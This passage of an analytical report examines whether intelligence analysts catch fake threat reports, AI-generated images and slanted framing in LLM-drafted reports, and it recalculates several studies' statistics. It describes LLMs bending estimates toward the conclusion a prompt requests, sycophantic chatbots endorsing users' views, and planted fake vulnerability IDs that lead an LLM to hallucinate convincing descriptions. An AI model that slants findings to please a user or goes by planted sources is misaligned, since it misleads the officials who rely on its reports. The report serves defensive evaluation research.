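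Doctors often find out whether they were right when a test result comes back or a patient fails to improve, which gives them some chance to learn when an LLM is unreliable. An analyst may wait years to learn that a judgement was wrong, or never learn it. Meanwhile, many of the claims she checks turn out to be sound, much as the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. Errors are probably also rarer in her drafts than in the trials, where half of the Lahore cases and 30% of the later mammograms came with wrong advice. For both reasons, analysts could be less alert than the doctors were.

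Some professions, such as law and journalism, resemble intelligence work more closely than medicine does because they involve checking a text against its sources. A lawyer checks a brief against the judgments it cites, and a journalist checks a story against interview notes. A trial that plants errors in such texts and counts both the errors caught and the correct passages rejected would probably predict analysts' performance better than another trial of diagnosis.

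## Adversarial content: fake threat reports and AI-generated images

The errors in the medical trials stood in for an LLM's accidental mistakes, but intelligence analysts also face opponents who try to mislead them. A hostile intelligence service can plant a post about armoured vehicles at Velm, and a criminal group can publish a false account of who carried out a cyberattack. Researchers have tested cybersecurity specialists on fake threat reports and US government intelligence analysts on AI-generated images.

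### Accidental and deliberate errors

An LLM's accidental error may be in a detail nobody needs, but opponents pick a false claim that will change a decision, preferably a claim the analyst already half believes. They can also learn which fakes succeed. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of one kind of fake and 10% of another. In a test with equal numbers of both, they catch 50%. But opponents who notice the difference will send only the kind that reviewers usually miss, and reviewers will then catch 10%.

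Style also stops being a useful clue. Many of the ChatGPT users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues recognised hallucinations by their poor quality, but opponents can discard clumsy drafts and correct the rest before publishing.

The biggest difference appears when the analyst opens the source. In the earlier example, where 4% of claims were false and the sources supported 95% of the sound ones, finding support for a claim cut her doubt to about 0.4%, because sources rarely support what an LLM has invented. If an opponent planted the sources, they support every false claim:

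0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2%

She should be slightly more doubtful than when she started, but she has followed her training and will probably feel reassured.

An LLM is unlikely to stop a planted claim from reaching the analyst. Chen and colleagues found that LLMs struggle to distinguish correct from incorrect information in threat research. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT invented software vulnerability IDs, and a single evaluator classed 97% of the resulting descriptions as reliable. An opponent who plants a fake ID can therefore cause an LLM to hallucinate a convincing description of a vulnerability that doesn't exist. According to Palmieri and colleagues, researchers have tested agentic systems only under benign conditions, with no opponent trying to mislead them.

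### The 9% figure

To plant a realistic number of fake items in a test, researchers would need to know how many such items analysts encounter at work. The best-known candidate is the 9% misinformation rate in OSINT communities on Twitter, reported in *OSINT – or BULLSHINT?* (Niu, Stillman and Kruspe, 2025). The study used nearly 2 million tweets about the war in Ukraine from about 1,040 accounts. Researchers had built this collection by searching for "OSINT" together with "Ukraine" or "Russia" and then following retweets and mentions. Palmieri and colleagues describe these accounts as professional OSINT communities, but this method also picks up people who merely talk about OSINT.

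Two ready-made classifiers then scored the 1.6 million tweets in the nine most relevant languages from 0 for fake to 1 for real. The average score was below 0.33 for 9.2% of tweets and above 0.66 for 65.1%. Nobody fact-checked the tweets, and one of the classifiers, judging by its name, was built to detect misinformation about COVID-19.

The share of false tweets cannot be calculated from the 9% without knowing how often the classifiers err. Classifiers that caught 80% of false tweets and wrongly flagged 8% of sound ones would flag about 9% of all tweets if only 2% were false. Classifiers that caught half of the false tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of sound ones would flag the same 9% if about 17% were false.

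Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the figure also includes honest mistakes, so researchers should not use it to decide what share of test items should be planted.

### Ten threat hunters and 112 texts

Palmieri and colleagues cite a five-year-old experiment against human review. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) recruited ten cybersecurity professionals and threat hunters (specialists who search networks for intruders) from US defence contractors. The participants had 15 years of experience on average.

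The test material consisted of 56 genuine threat reports and 56 fakes from a fine-tuned language model, none longer than 500 words. The fakes contained a wrong attack method, product or attacker, according to UMBC Ebiquity Lab's *Misinformation risk and the security community* (2021). The researchers divided the texts into two sets, each with 28 genuine reports and 28 fakes, so that nobody saw a genuine report and its fake counterpart. Each participant labelled one set, relying only on their own knowledge, because the rules prohibited search engines and other outside sources. Together they made 560 judgements:

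| Text | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 206 | 74 |
| Fake | 220 | 60 |

If a hit is a fake report judged fake, the hit rate is 21% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of about −0.2 and a c of about 0.7. The participants showed no ability to tell fake reports from genuine ones, and they judged about three quarters of all the reports genuine.

The paper and the UMBC Ebiquity Lab article both give an accuracy of 36.8%, which would be much worse than guessing. This appears to be a mistake. It equals the 206 correctly accepted reports divided by all 560 judgements, which leaves out the 60 fakes that participants caught. Counting those, accuracy is 266 out of 560, or 47.5%, which is consistent with guessing.

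Ranade and colleagues conclude that the professionals were equally likely to consider the fakes true. Their data don't show that participants accepted genuine reports more often than fakes, but that doesn't establish that there was no difference. Participants accepted fakes 5 percentage points more often than genuine reports, and even if all 560 judgements were independent, the 95% interval would run from 2 points less often to 12 points more often. It should be wider, because ten people made all the judgements. To demonstrate equivalence, the researchers would have had to state in advance which differences were too small to matter, say up to 5 points either way, and then find an interval entirely within those limits. Pooled counts can also hide differences between individuals. One participant who caught most of the fakes would barely change the total if the other nine did badly.

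The ban on outside sources is a more serious limitation, because experts at work can look things up. The experiment tested only whether they can recognise a false report by reading it. One of the paper's examples of fake text describes APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian, which a quick search would have exposed. A search would help much less with a false report about a new attack that nobody else has described.

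### Later tests of fake threat reports

*What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025) repeated the exercise with 10 cybersecurity professionals and 11 cybersecurity students. Each judged 100 short descriptions of threats, half written by people and half by a small fine-tuned language model. Their average accuracy was 49.95%. They recognised about 21 of the 50 generated texts and wrongly flagged about 21 of the 50 human-written ones as generated, so d′ was zero.

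These results are better evidence than Ranade's that readers could not tell the difference. The 95% interval for average accuracy runs from about 48% to 52%. If everyone had tossed a coin for each of the 100 items, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5 points. The actual figure was 5.08, so there is no sign that the average hides a few skilled participants. Pietrzak and colleagues thought the professionals did somewhat better than the students, but no professional scored above 57%.

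The researchers chose the most realistic texts their model had produced. This would exaggerate how hard fake text is to detect if analysts usually saw unselected LLM text, but it is a fair choice for testing adversarial content because opponents would also select their best texts.

Participants tended to accept generated texts that had a personal voice or many technical terms and proper names. They were more suspicious of long lists and rejected some genuine texts that contained odd names or few technical details. These features have little to do with whether an attack took place.

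Participants in the experiment also judged who wrote the text, not whether it was true. An honest company may use an LLM to write up a real attack, and a person may write a false report by hand. An analyst who assumed that LLM-written reports are false and human-written ones are true would misjudge both, even after identifying the authors correctly.

Some LLMs were much better than people at telling which of the same 100 texts were generated. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 46 of the 50 generated texts and wrongly flagged 9 genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 39 and wrongly flagged 4, while GPT-4o was barely better than chance, with 52% accuracy. The generated texts evidently contained traces that people missed. But if fakes were rare, most flags from a detector with Gemini's error rates would be wrong. With 10 fakes among 1,000 reports, it would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 178 genuine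 ones, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) also found that human annotators could not distinguish generated threat reports from genuine ones, whether or not they had a background in computer science. The models in these experiments are old or small by current standards. Text from a newer model would probably be at least as fluent, but readers' accuracy could not fall much further because they already score no better than chance.

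### Thirty-two analysts and AI-generated images

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested whether 32 US government intelligence analysts, recruited through a research laboratory in North Carolina, could tell real photographs of people from AI-generated ones. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session and then judged 40 more, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. The study is the most direct evidence on the profession, although it concerns images and not reports.

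The images came from a pool of 47 real photographs and 50 images made with generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Nearly every generated image had a real counterpart with a similar scene and pose, so participants could not identify the generated images by subject alone. In the training session, an expert used 50 generated and 7 real images to point out typical flaws, including malformed hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work and shadows that fall the wrong way. The expert also warned against relying too heavily on any single sign.

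Before the training, analysts did no better than the public, so their experience in judging evidence seems not to have helped them at this task. Their accuracy was about 72% by the paper's main measure, compared with roughly 75% for members of the public in an earlier study that used a larger pool of the same images.

Kamali and colleagues report that the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4), but this figure does not appear to measure the training's effect. The reported gain came mainly from a 14-point improvement on real images. That would be an important result if the training had caused it, because earlier training had often made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of real pictures.

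### Recalculating the effect of the training

The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The published regression coefficients are enough to reconstruct the average accuracy of each group:

| Images | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
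| Set A | 72% (group A–B) | 78% (group B–A) | 6 points |
| Set B | 68% (group B–A) | 73% (group A–B) | 5 points |

On the same images, trained analysts therefore did 5 or 6 points better than untrained ones. The paper describes this comparison as the purpose of the design, but the effect it reports is the difference between the two groups' gains. Group B–A gained 10 points (from 68% to 78%) and Group A–B gained 1 point (from 72% to 73%), so the reported effect is 9 points.

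Both groups received the training, so subtracting one gain from the other removes its effect. Let t be the effect of the training and s the amount by which set A is easier than set B. Group B–A moved to the easier set and gained t + s, while group A–B moved to the harder set and gained t − s:

(t + s) − (t − s) = 2s

The 9 points are therefore twice the difference in difficulty between the sets. To find the effect of the training, one has to average the two gains instead:

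½ [(t + s) + (t − s)] = t ≈ ½ (10 + 1) = 5.5 points

The interval around this average is half as wide as the published one, because the sum and the difference of two independent gains are equally uncertain and the average is half the sum. It runs from about 2 to 9 points. The same calculation for each type of image gives:

| Images | Gain reported in the paper | Gain recalculated from the coefficients |
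|---|---|---|
| All | 9 (2.7 to 15.4) | 5.5 (2 to 9) |
| Real | 14 (0.7 to 27.7) | 3 (−4 to 10) |
| AI-generated | 4 (−5.8 to 13.8) | 8 (3 to 13) |

The paper does not report these recalculated gains, which could be off by nearly a point because its published coefficients are rounded. In the recalculation, most of the improvement is on AI-generated images and the gain on real images may be zero, which reverses the paper's main finding.

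Other results in the paper fit the recalculation better than the published interpretation. For portraits, Kamali and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 69.3% and a training effect of 39.8 points, which would bring accuracy to 109%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the figure more plausibly reflects a difference in difficulty of about 20 points between the portraits in the two sets. They also report gains of 9.2 points for analysts with no experience in digital forensics, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year. Each group made up about a third of the participants, so the average gain should be close to 5.5 points and could not be 9.

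The paper's signal detection analysis supports the same conclusion. It averages over both orders of the image sets, so the difference in difficulty largely cancels out. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, more than chance would easily produce, and the criterion (c) fell by 0.12, a non-significant shift towards calling images AI-generated. If false alarms on real images had fallen by 14 points while hits rose by only 4, c would have risen.

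So the analysts probably did improve, but by less than reported, and mostly at recognising fakes. Repeating the published analysis with a different regression method, or without the five images that also appeared in the training, doesn't correct this because both checks use the same subtraction.

The experiment also cannot separate the effects of training from those of practice. Every analyst had judged 40 images before the second test, and some may have improved from that practice alone. A third group could have attended a 30-minute talk on another subject between the tests. If its scores had also risen by 5 points, the training would have added almost nothing.

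Even if the whole gain came from the training, it may not last. The second test came immediately after the training, which taught people to spot flaws typical of 2024 image generators. Newer generators may no longer produce those flaws.

The reconstructed averages also allow a rough comparison with the threat reports. A hit is again a fake recognised as fake:

| Experiment | Who judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
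|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranade and colleagues, threat reports | 10 professionals | 21% | 26% | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Pietrzak and colleagues, threat reports | 10 professionals, 11 students | 43% | 43% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Kamali and colleagues, images before training | 32 intelligence analysts | 78% | 36% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Kamali and colleagues, images after training | The same analysts | 86% | 33% | 1.5 | −0.3 |

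The people and the material differ too much to rank the professions. Scores were probably better on images because the generators of 2024 left visible flaws, while a false sentence can be as well formed as a true one. Even after training, the analysts called about a third of the real photographs AI-generated. An analyst who did this at work would discard a lot of good evidence.

### Evidence from outside the document

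In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image showing severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services were delayed, as Kamali and colleagues recount. The inspection settled the matter without anyone having to decide whether the image was real. It would also have exposed a real photograph of another damaged bridge passed off as this one, which no test for AI generation could catch. But checking caused the delay, and a delay may be all an opponent wants.

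Analysts can rarely inspect the scene themselves, so they look for other sources. More sources help only if they are independent. Suppose three dock workers at Velm each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting armoured vehicles. If each reports what he saw himself, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two copied the first, that chance is still 10%.

Copying is hard to spot when reputable accounts do it. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) examined accounts that had posted false claims about the war in Ukraine and found that 39.4% were verified, at a time when Twitter still checked identities before verifying accounts. An official UK Ministry of Defence channel had three such posts. Only about 12% of the accounts were created after the invasion began, so an analyst who distrusted new accounts would have missed most of these claims. She needs to find out who made a claim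 first and how that person could have known.

Software can do part of this search. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris present VeraCTI, a tool that looks for other articles on the same threat, checks technical traces such as IP addresses against outside databases, and estimates how likely a report is to be false. They tested it on 50 genuine reports, 50 fabricated ones and 50 genuine ones with key details altered. It correctly classified 96% of the fabricated reports but only 78% of the altered ones. An opponent would therefore be more likely to get past the tool by altering key details in a genuine report than by inventing an attack.

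The tool also misclassified 12% of the genuine reports. Many of these errors involved unusual technical details or new threats that other sources had not yet documented. Any method that treats missing confirmation as a warning sign is prone to the same errors, and the affected reports may be the ones analysts most want to read early.

VeraCTI can also overstate how much confirmation it has found. In an example from the paper, the tool lists six pages as support for a report on a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a widely used software framework. At least two of them are mainly about a similar but later vulnerability, yet the tool gives each a match score of 9 out of 10. Janku and colleagues did not test whether analysts catch more false reports when they use the tool.

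To test analysts on planted content, researchers would need more than a report and its sources, because a participant who searched the real internet for an invented event would learn only that it was invented. They could instead supply a closed archive with the dock worker's earlier posts, accounts from other witnesses, several copies of his story and perhaps a shipping record that contradicts it. For some planted claims, the archive should contain no disproof. The correct response is then to call the claim unconfirmed, because the archive gives participants no grounds for confidently rejecting it, even though it is false.

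Participants in all these experiments also judged the fake itself, whereas many analysts would first encounter it in an LLM's summary. The test could therefore give half of its participants the dock worker's post and the other half only the Velm draft, with a link to the post. The draft replaces the post's wording with smooth prose and identifies its author only as "a social media user who describes himself as a dock worker". If this makes the deception harder to catch, participants given the draft should consult the archive less often and accept the claim more often.

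## Biased framing: measuring a slant that contains no false claim

An expert labelling the claims in the Velm draft would mark "Satellite imagery from 4 May does not rule out a military presence" as supported, although the sentence leaves out that the company saw no military vehicles. Researchers who scored reviewers against an answer key of true and false claims would have to count an objection to this sentence as a false alarm.

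A third label for misleading claims would not cover omissions, such as the dredging, or a slant that builds up from several small choices, each of which an editor could defend. Researchers therefore have to measure how the whole report affects the reader's judgement.

### Five ways to slant a report

"Slant" is too vague to test as it stands, but researchers can split it into parts and vary each one:

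| Part | Version that suggests military use | Version that suggests ordinary maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | Leaves out the dredging | Leaves out the dock worker's post |
| Order | Opens with the armoured vehicles and ends with the dredging | Opens with the dredging and ends with the vehicles |
| Loaded wording | The port authority "sealed off" the terminal | The terminal "paused for upkeep" |
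| Unequal scrutiny | Asks whether the port authority is hiding something, but accepts the dock worker's word | Asks who the dock worker is, but accepts the notice |
| Stated confidence | Military use is "very likely" | Military use is "very unlikely" |

A report can also mislead readers by expressing too little confidence. If a clear image had shown tanks on the quay, it would be misleading to write that military use "cannot be excluded".

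Changing all five parts at once should produce the largest effect, but it doesn't show which part caused it. Changing one part at a time does, but it requires more reports and participants.

### Two slanted reports and a balanced one

The researchers prepare three reports from the same saved sources. One leans towards military use, one towards maintenance, and one is balanced. All three contain only supported claims and have about the same length and number of citations. The researchers randomly assign each analyst one report, then ask every analyst the same question, such as how likely it is that the navy will base ships at Velm within a year.

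The researchers wait until after that to ask whether the report favoured a conclusion, which one, and how people could tell, because asking about slant first would put people on guard and change their estimates. Asking for an estimate before people read the report makes the comparison more precise, but they may then defend the number they wrote down.

Researchers can write the slant themselves or use whatever slant an LLM shows without instructions. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), a study of voters, took the second approach. In it, 695 people discussed politics with one of three LLMs that nobody had told to persuade them, while 240 others only wrote down their own thoughts. Using an LLM's own slant is more realistic, but that slant may be too weak to measure in a small study.

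Participants also need access to the sources. Without it, someone whose report omits the dredging has different evidence from someone whose report mentions it, so even careful readers would give different estimates. If everyone can open the port notice, the remaining difference in estimates shows how much slant their checking failed to correct. Slant created only by order or wording doesn't raise this problem, because both versions can contain the same facts.

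### Influence and recognition

Influence is the difference in mean judgement between readers of the two slanted reports. Recognition is the share of those readers who say their report is slanted and correctly name the direction.

Suppose readers of the military version put the probability of a naval base at 62% on average, and readers of the maintenance version put it at 48%. The influence is 14 percentage points. If readers of the balanced report average 53%, the military version raised estimates by 9 points and the maintenance version lowered them by 5. The balanced report also provides a false-alarm rate. Suppose 30% of readers of the two slanted versions identify the slant. If 10% of the balanced report's readers say that it leans towards military use, some of the 30% may be people who suspect every report.

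An analyst can recognise a slant without knowing how far to correct for it. She may sense that the draft favours the military explanation and still not know about the dredging until she opens the notice. If she just lowers her estimate by a guessed amount, she may lower it too little or too much.

The averages alone cannot show whether noticing the slant helped people correct for it. The overall average shift would be 14 points if the 30% who noticed corrected completely and the other 70% moved by an average of 20 points (14 ÷ 0.7), but also if both groups moved by an average of 14 points.

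Comparing readers who noticed the slant with those who did not is an unreliable way to test whether noticing protects them. An analyst who already thought the port was civilian is more likely to object to the military version, and she would have given a low estimate anyway. Noticing would then seem to protect readers even if it had no effect. A fairer test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of the readers, in a note, which way the report leans, without supplying the missing evidence.

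### Changes of tone in LLM summaries

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) gives 21.86% as the rate at which LLMs introduce slant. The researchers had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often the two labels differed. The 21.86% is the plain average of eight results, which range from 14.5% to 34.5%.

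Most of the changes were to or from neutral. Reversals from positive to negative, or the other way, occurred in 0.1% to 4.0% of summaries, depending on the model and the material.

Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, the labels would differ for about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.08 × 0.92) even if every summary kept the original tone. Three of the four models scored between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews. Labelling errors probably account for less than 15%, since GPT-4o-mini would often make the same mistake on a review and its summary, but the paper doesn't estimate how much.

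Tone is also a poor measure of slant. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults and says he is returning it. The summary mentions all three. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, although many readers would call the summary fair. The reverse error, missing a slant because the tone hasn't changed, is more serious for intelligence work. A report that leaves out the dredging can be as neutral in tone as one that includes it.

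Alessa and colleagues also tested for one kind of order effect and found that about 6% of summaries resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. This may be reasonable when the opening contains the main point. Attempts to fix the problems had mixed results. When told to stay unbiased and preserve the tone, one small model changed the tone in 25.5% of its review summaries, down from 34.5%, but another changed it in 24.0%, up from 14.9%. The models were small or old even in 2025, and nobody tested whether the summaries changed readers' judgements.

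### Requests that suggest the answer

An analyst can also introduce the slant herself when she words her request. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 LLMs invented data on hospital prices before and after mergers. They constructed the data so that mergers raised prices by an average of 4.17% by the end of the period. They then worded the request in three ways, using the same data each time: determine the effect, show that prices had risen, or show that they had not. Each model answered each wording 15 or 30 times.

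Estimates tended to shift toward the conclusion the prompt asked for. When asked to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates than when asked neutrally. These models were among the most accurate under the neutral wording. The same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops.

Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to "show" a result could present its findings charitably without changing the estimate. They are answering the possible objection that such a request is an instruction to argue one side, and that the models merely obeyed. Their answer is convincing for intelligence reports, because the minister or commander who reads the estimate never sees the request.

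It is less certain that accuracy itself makes models easier to sway. The newer models in the study were more accurate and more compliant, so something else about recent training could explain both. The experiment also used statistical data with a definite answer, so it doesn't show how far the same models would slant a summary of a port notice and a social media post.

Before testing any analysts, an agency can run a similar check on its own system by asking for the Velm report in neutral, military and civilian wordings. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses the same logic, asking each question with and without a mistaken belief from the user. Subtracting the errors that occur both times leaves those the user's belief caused. An informal version, which takes a minute, is to suggest opposite claims to a chatbot and see whether it agrees with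 both. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user suggests that films are getting longer or shorter.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on the public show that slanted LLMs can shift the views of people who do not notice the slant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 US adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

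In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations in the favourable group and 0.19 in the critical group, which left the two groups roughly 0.4 standard deviations apart. The assistant's slant also showed in the posts of people who spent four to six minutes writing them, so haste does not explain all of the effect.

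People were less likely to notice the slant when they agreed with it. Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who did not. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their original views only at the end, to avoid committing them to an answer, and by then the assistant had slightly shifted the views they reported. This makes the comparison less precise, though the gap is large.

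The gap is a problem for analysts who word their requests towards the answer they expect, because the draft will tend to lean their way and people seem least likely to notice a slant they agree with. A test of analysts should therefore report recognition separately for those who agreed with the slant and those who did not. An overall rate of 20% could be the average of 10% in one group and 30% in the other. The researchers could ask about the analysts' views some weeks before the test, among other questions, so that the analysts do not feel bound by their answers or guess the purpose.

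*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 paper, extended the method to subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that attitudes moved towards the AI's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that about three quarters of participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

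The researchers also told some participants that the AI was biased, either before or after the task. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that neither warning reduced the shift. This is the best evidence here that knowing about a slant does not remove its influence, because the researchers told participants about the bias instead of waiting to see who noticed it. But a general warning is less useful than spotting a particular omission, and participants were writing opinions with no source documents to consult.

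### Chatbots that take sides

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the design with two slanted versions and a balanced one. The researchers randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants discussed two obscure political topics with the model. In the other, they divided a city's spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, before and after getting its advice.

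Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 9.3) and raised education by 5.0 (2.6 to 7.4). Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot, 12 were statistically significant.

In the groups with a slanted chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. This figure may overstate recognition, because it includes anyone who suspected the opposite slant. It also means little without the share of people who thought the neutral chatbot was biased. People who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not, but Fisher and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The comparison is also weak because people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias.

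The slanted chatbots differed from the neutral one in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative chatbot, for example, talked more about security. The slanted chatbots did not differ significantly from the neutral one in persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority, so a reviewer trained to spot manipulative language could easily miss the slant. Researchers with few participants should therefore probably test omission and emphasis before loaded wording.

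In one analysis, people who said they knew more about AI than the general public were swayed less. Because they rated their own knowledge and many comparisons showed no clear difference, the result is a reason to test AI training for analysts, but not yet to rely on it.

In three experiments with 3,285 participants, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that short conversations with chatbots that endorsed people's political views made people more extreme in those views and more certain of them. One-sided facts caused this effect, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged their views as highly biased.

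People who call a text biased may mean only that they disagree with it, so researchers should require an analyst who reports a slant to say what the report left out or overstated. They can then check her answer against the changes they made to it.

None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts, and most asked for opinions instead of judgements from evidence. Analysts estimating the future of a port have documents to check and professional reasons to be careful, so slanted framing may well sway them less. But they may also start with no strong view about Velm, which could make them easier to sway.

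### Whose balance counts

Even a report that researchers intend as neutral can influence people. On topics that liberals usually support, Fisher's neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. The chatbot may have been slanted, or a fair account of the facts may have favoured that side. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows what view a well-informed person should have reached.

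Experts asked to define the balanced view may not agree on it. Allen and Peterson describe a study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. One team estimated that the factor they were studying slightly reduced the odds of the outcome (an odds ratio of 0.89), while another estimated that it nearly tripled them (2.93). Neither the researchers' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained the variation, so a more expert panel would not necessarily agree more.

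Experts may agree more easily about smaller questions. When Jakesch and colleagues asked online workers which side a single sentence supported, pairs of labels agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.76). Judging which side a sentence favours is much simpler than judging whether a whole report favours that side too much. Researchers could therefore use raters to confirm that the two slanted reports lean in opposite directions, and separately ask a panel for the probability of a naval base. If the panel's independent answers range from 40% to 65%, neither 62% nor 48% is clearly wrong.

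Influence has a practical advantage in this dispute because it can be measured without a correct answer. If two groups given the same sources estimate 62% and 48% only because their reports were drafted differently, at least one estimate is off. The balanced report helps show where the movement came from, but the 14-point gap can be measured without it.

To find out which group is wrong, researchers need cases with a known answer, as in Allen and Peterson's invented data. Real past events are less helpful. If the navy did move to Velm, that would not show that 62% was a better estimate than 48%, since events with a 48% probability happen almost half the time. Researchers would need many cases to tell whether events that readers rate at 62% happen about 62% of the time.

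A justified conclusion can also look like bias. If satellite images showed warships at new naval piers, a fair report would say firmly that the port was becoming a base, and a report that gave the dredging equal space would be slanted. A good test includes some cases like this, which can show whether reviewers raise false alarms about the firm report or fail to notice that the evenly divided one understates confidence.

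Political disagreement makes slant harder to measure, as with the 19 products that the CIA retracted or revised in 2026. For new cases, researchers could write two reports with equally strong evidence, one whose conclusion suits a government and one whose conclusion embarrasses it. A reviewer who accepts the first and rejects the second is probably judging the conclusion. Making the evidence equally strong would be difficult, though, and the people writing the reports have political views too.

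### The tradecraft standards as a scoring guide

The US tradecraft standards turn some of this dispute into narrower questions, such as whether the Velm report mentions the dredging, acknowledges the contrary satellite evidence and separates the dock worker's account from its own conclusion. These checks cover omitted evidence and some unequal scrutiny.

The numerical ranges help measure slant in stated confidence. "Very likely" means 80–95%, so if a draft calls military use "very likely" and every member of an expert panel puts it below 65%, the draft overstates the probability by at least 15 points, if the panel's estimates are sound.

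The standards are weaker on order and emphasis. A report could discuss armoured vehicles for three paragraphs, mention the dredging in its last sentence and still satisfy a scorer who only checks that the alternative is there. Scorers also have to decide which alternatives are plausible and which contrary facts are significant, and people with different views of Velm are likely to disagree on both.

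Researchers can also use the three reports to test the guide. Two scorers apply the standards to each report without knowing which version it is, and the researchers compare the scores with each report's effect on readers. If the military version passes every check but still raises readers' estimates by 9 points, an agency should not take a good tradecraft score as evidence that a report is free of slant.

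## What small usability studies can and cannot show

Intelligence analysts are hard to recruit, partly because many have signed confidentiality agreements, so the studies closest to their work are small. Most of these studies were designed to improve a tool, not to test its users.

Srikanth, Hasanuzzaman and Meem (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of LLMs in Threat Intelligence Enrichment*, watched ten people with cybersecurity experience try chatbots on data about attacks. Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, interviewed and observed ten military intelligence analysts to design a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *OSINT Clinic*, worked for an academic year with six undergraduates learning OSINT. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran the only randomised experiment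 of the four, testing a demonstrator called deepCOM on soldiers at a German military university.

None of these studies scored error detection:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers recorded | Why it gives no hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues | 10 people with cybersecurity experience | Difficulties in using five chatbots | No answer key for the chatbots' output |
| Gangi Reddy and colleagues | 10 military intelligence analysts | Use of the system, opinions and wishes | Nobody checked the analysts' verdicts on accuracy |
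| Mukhopadhyay | 6 undergraduates | Use of ChatGPT, difficulties and wishes | No count of errors caught or missed |
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29 soldiers on an intelligence master's course | Agreement with seven experts | Accepting an error and running out of time both lowered the score |

### Watching people work

Small studies are good at showing how people use a tool. Srikanth and colleagues gave each participant about 25 minutes with each of two chatbots and asked them to think aloud. Participants had to load a file of attack data, get the chatbot to sort it and summarise what the attackers had done, and assess the result. Copilot and Cohere did not accept the file. All four people who used Copilot had trouble because it did not retain earlier conversations, and three of the four who used Meta AI found its reports incomplete. A developer can fix such problems without knowing what share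 of analysts would run into them.

Assessing the result is close to what a reviewer does, but without an answer key nobody knows whether the participants' assessments were right. Palmieri and colleagues write that these participants named hallucination as a main barrier to adoption, but the original paper reports no such complaint from them and mentions hallucination only as background. It also contains careless errors, such as describing Copilot as a programming language for monitoring real-time systems, which is a different product with the same name.

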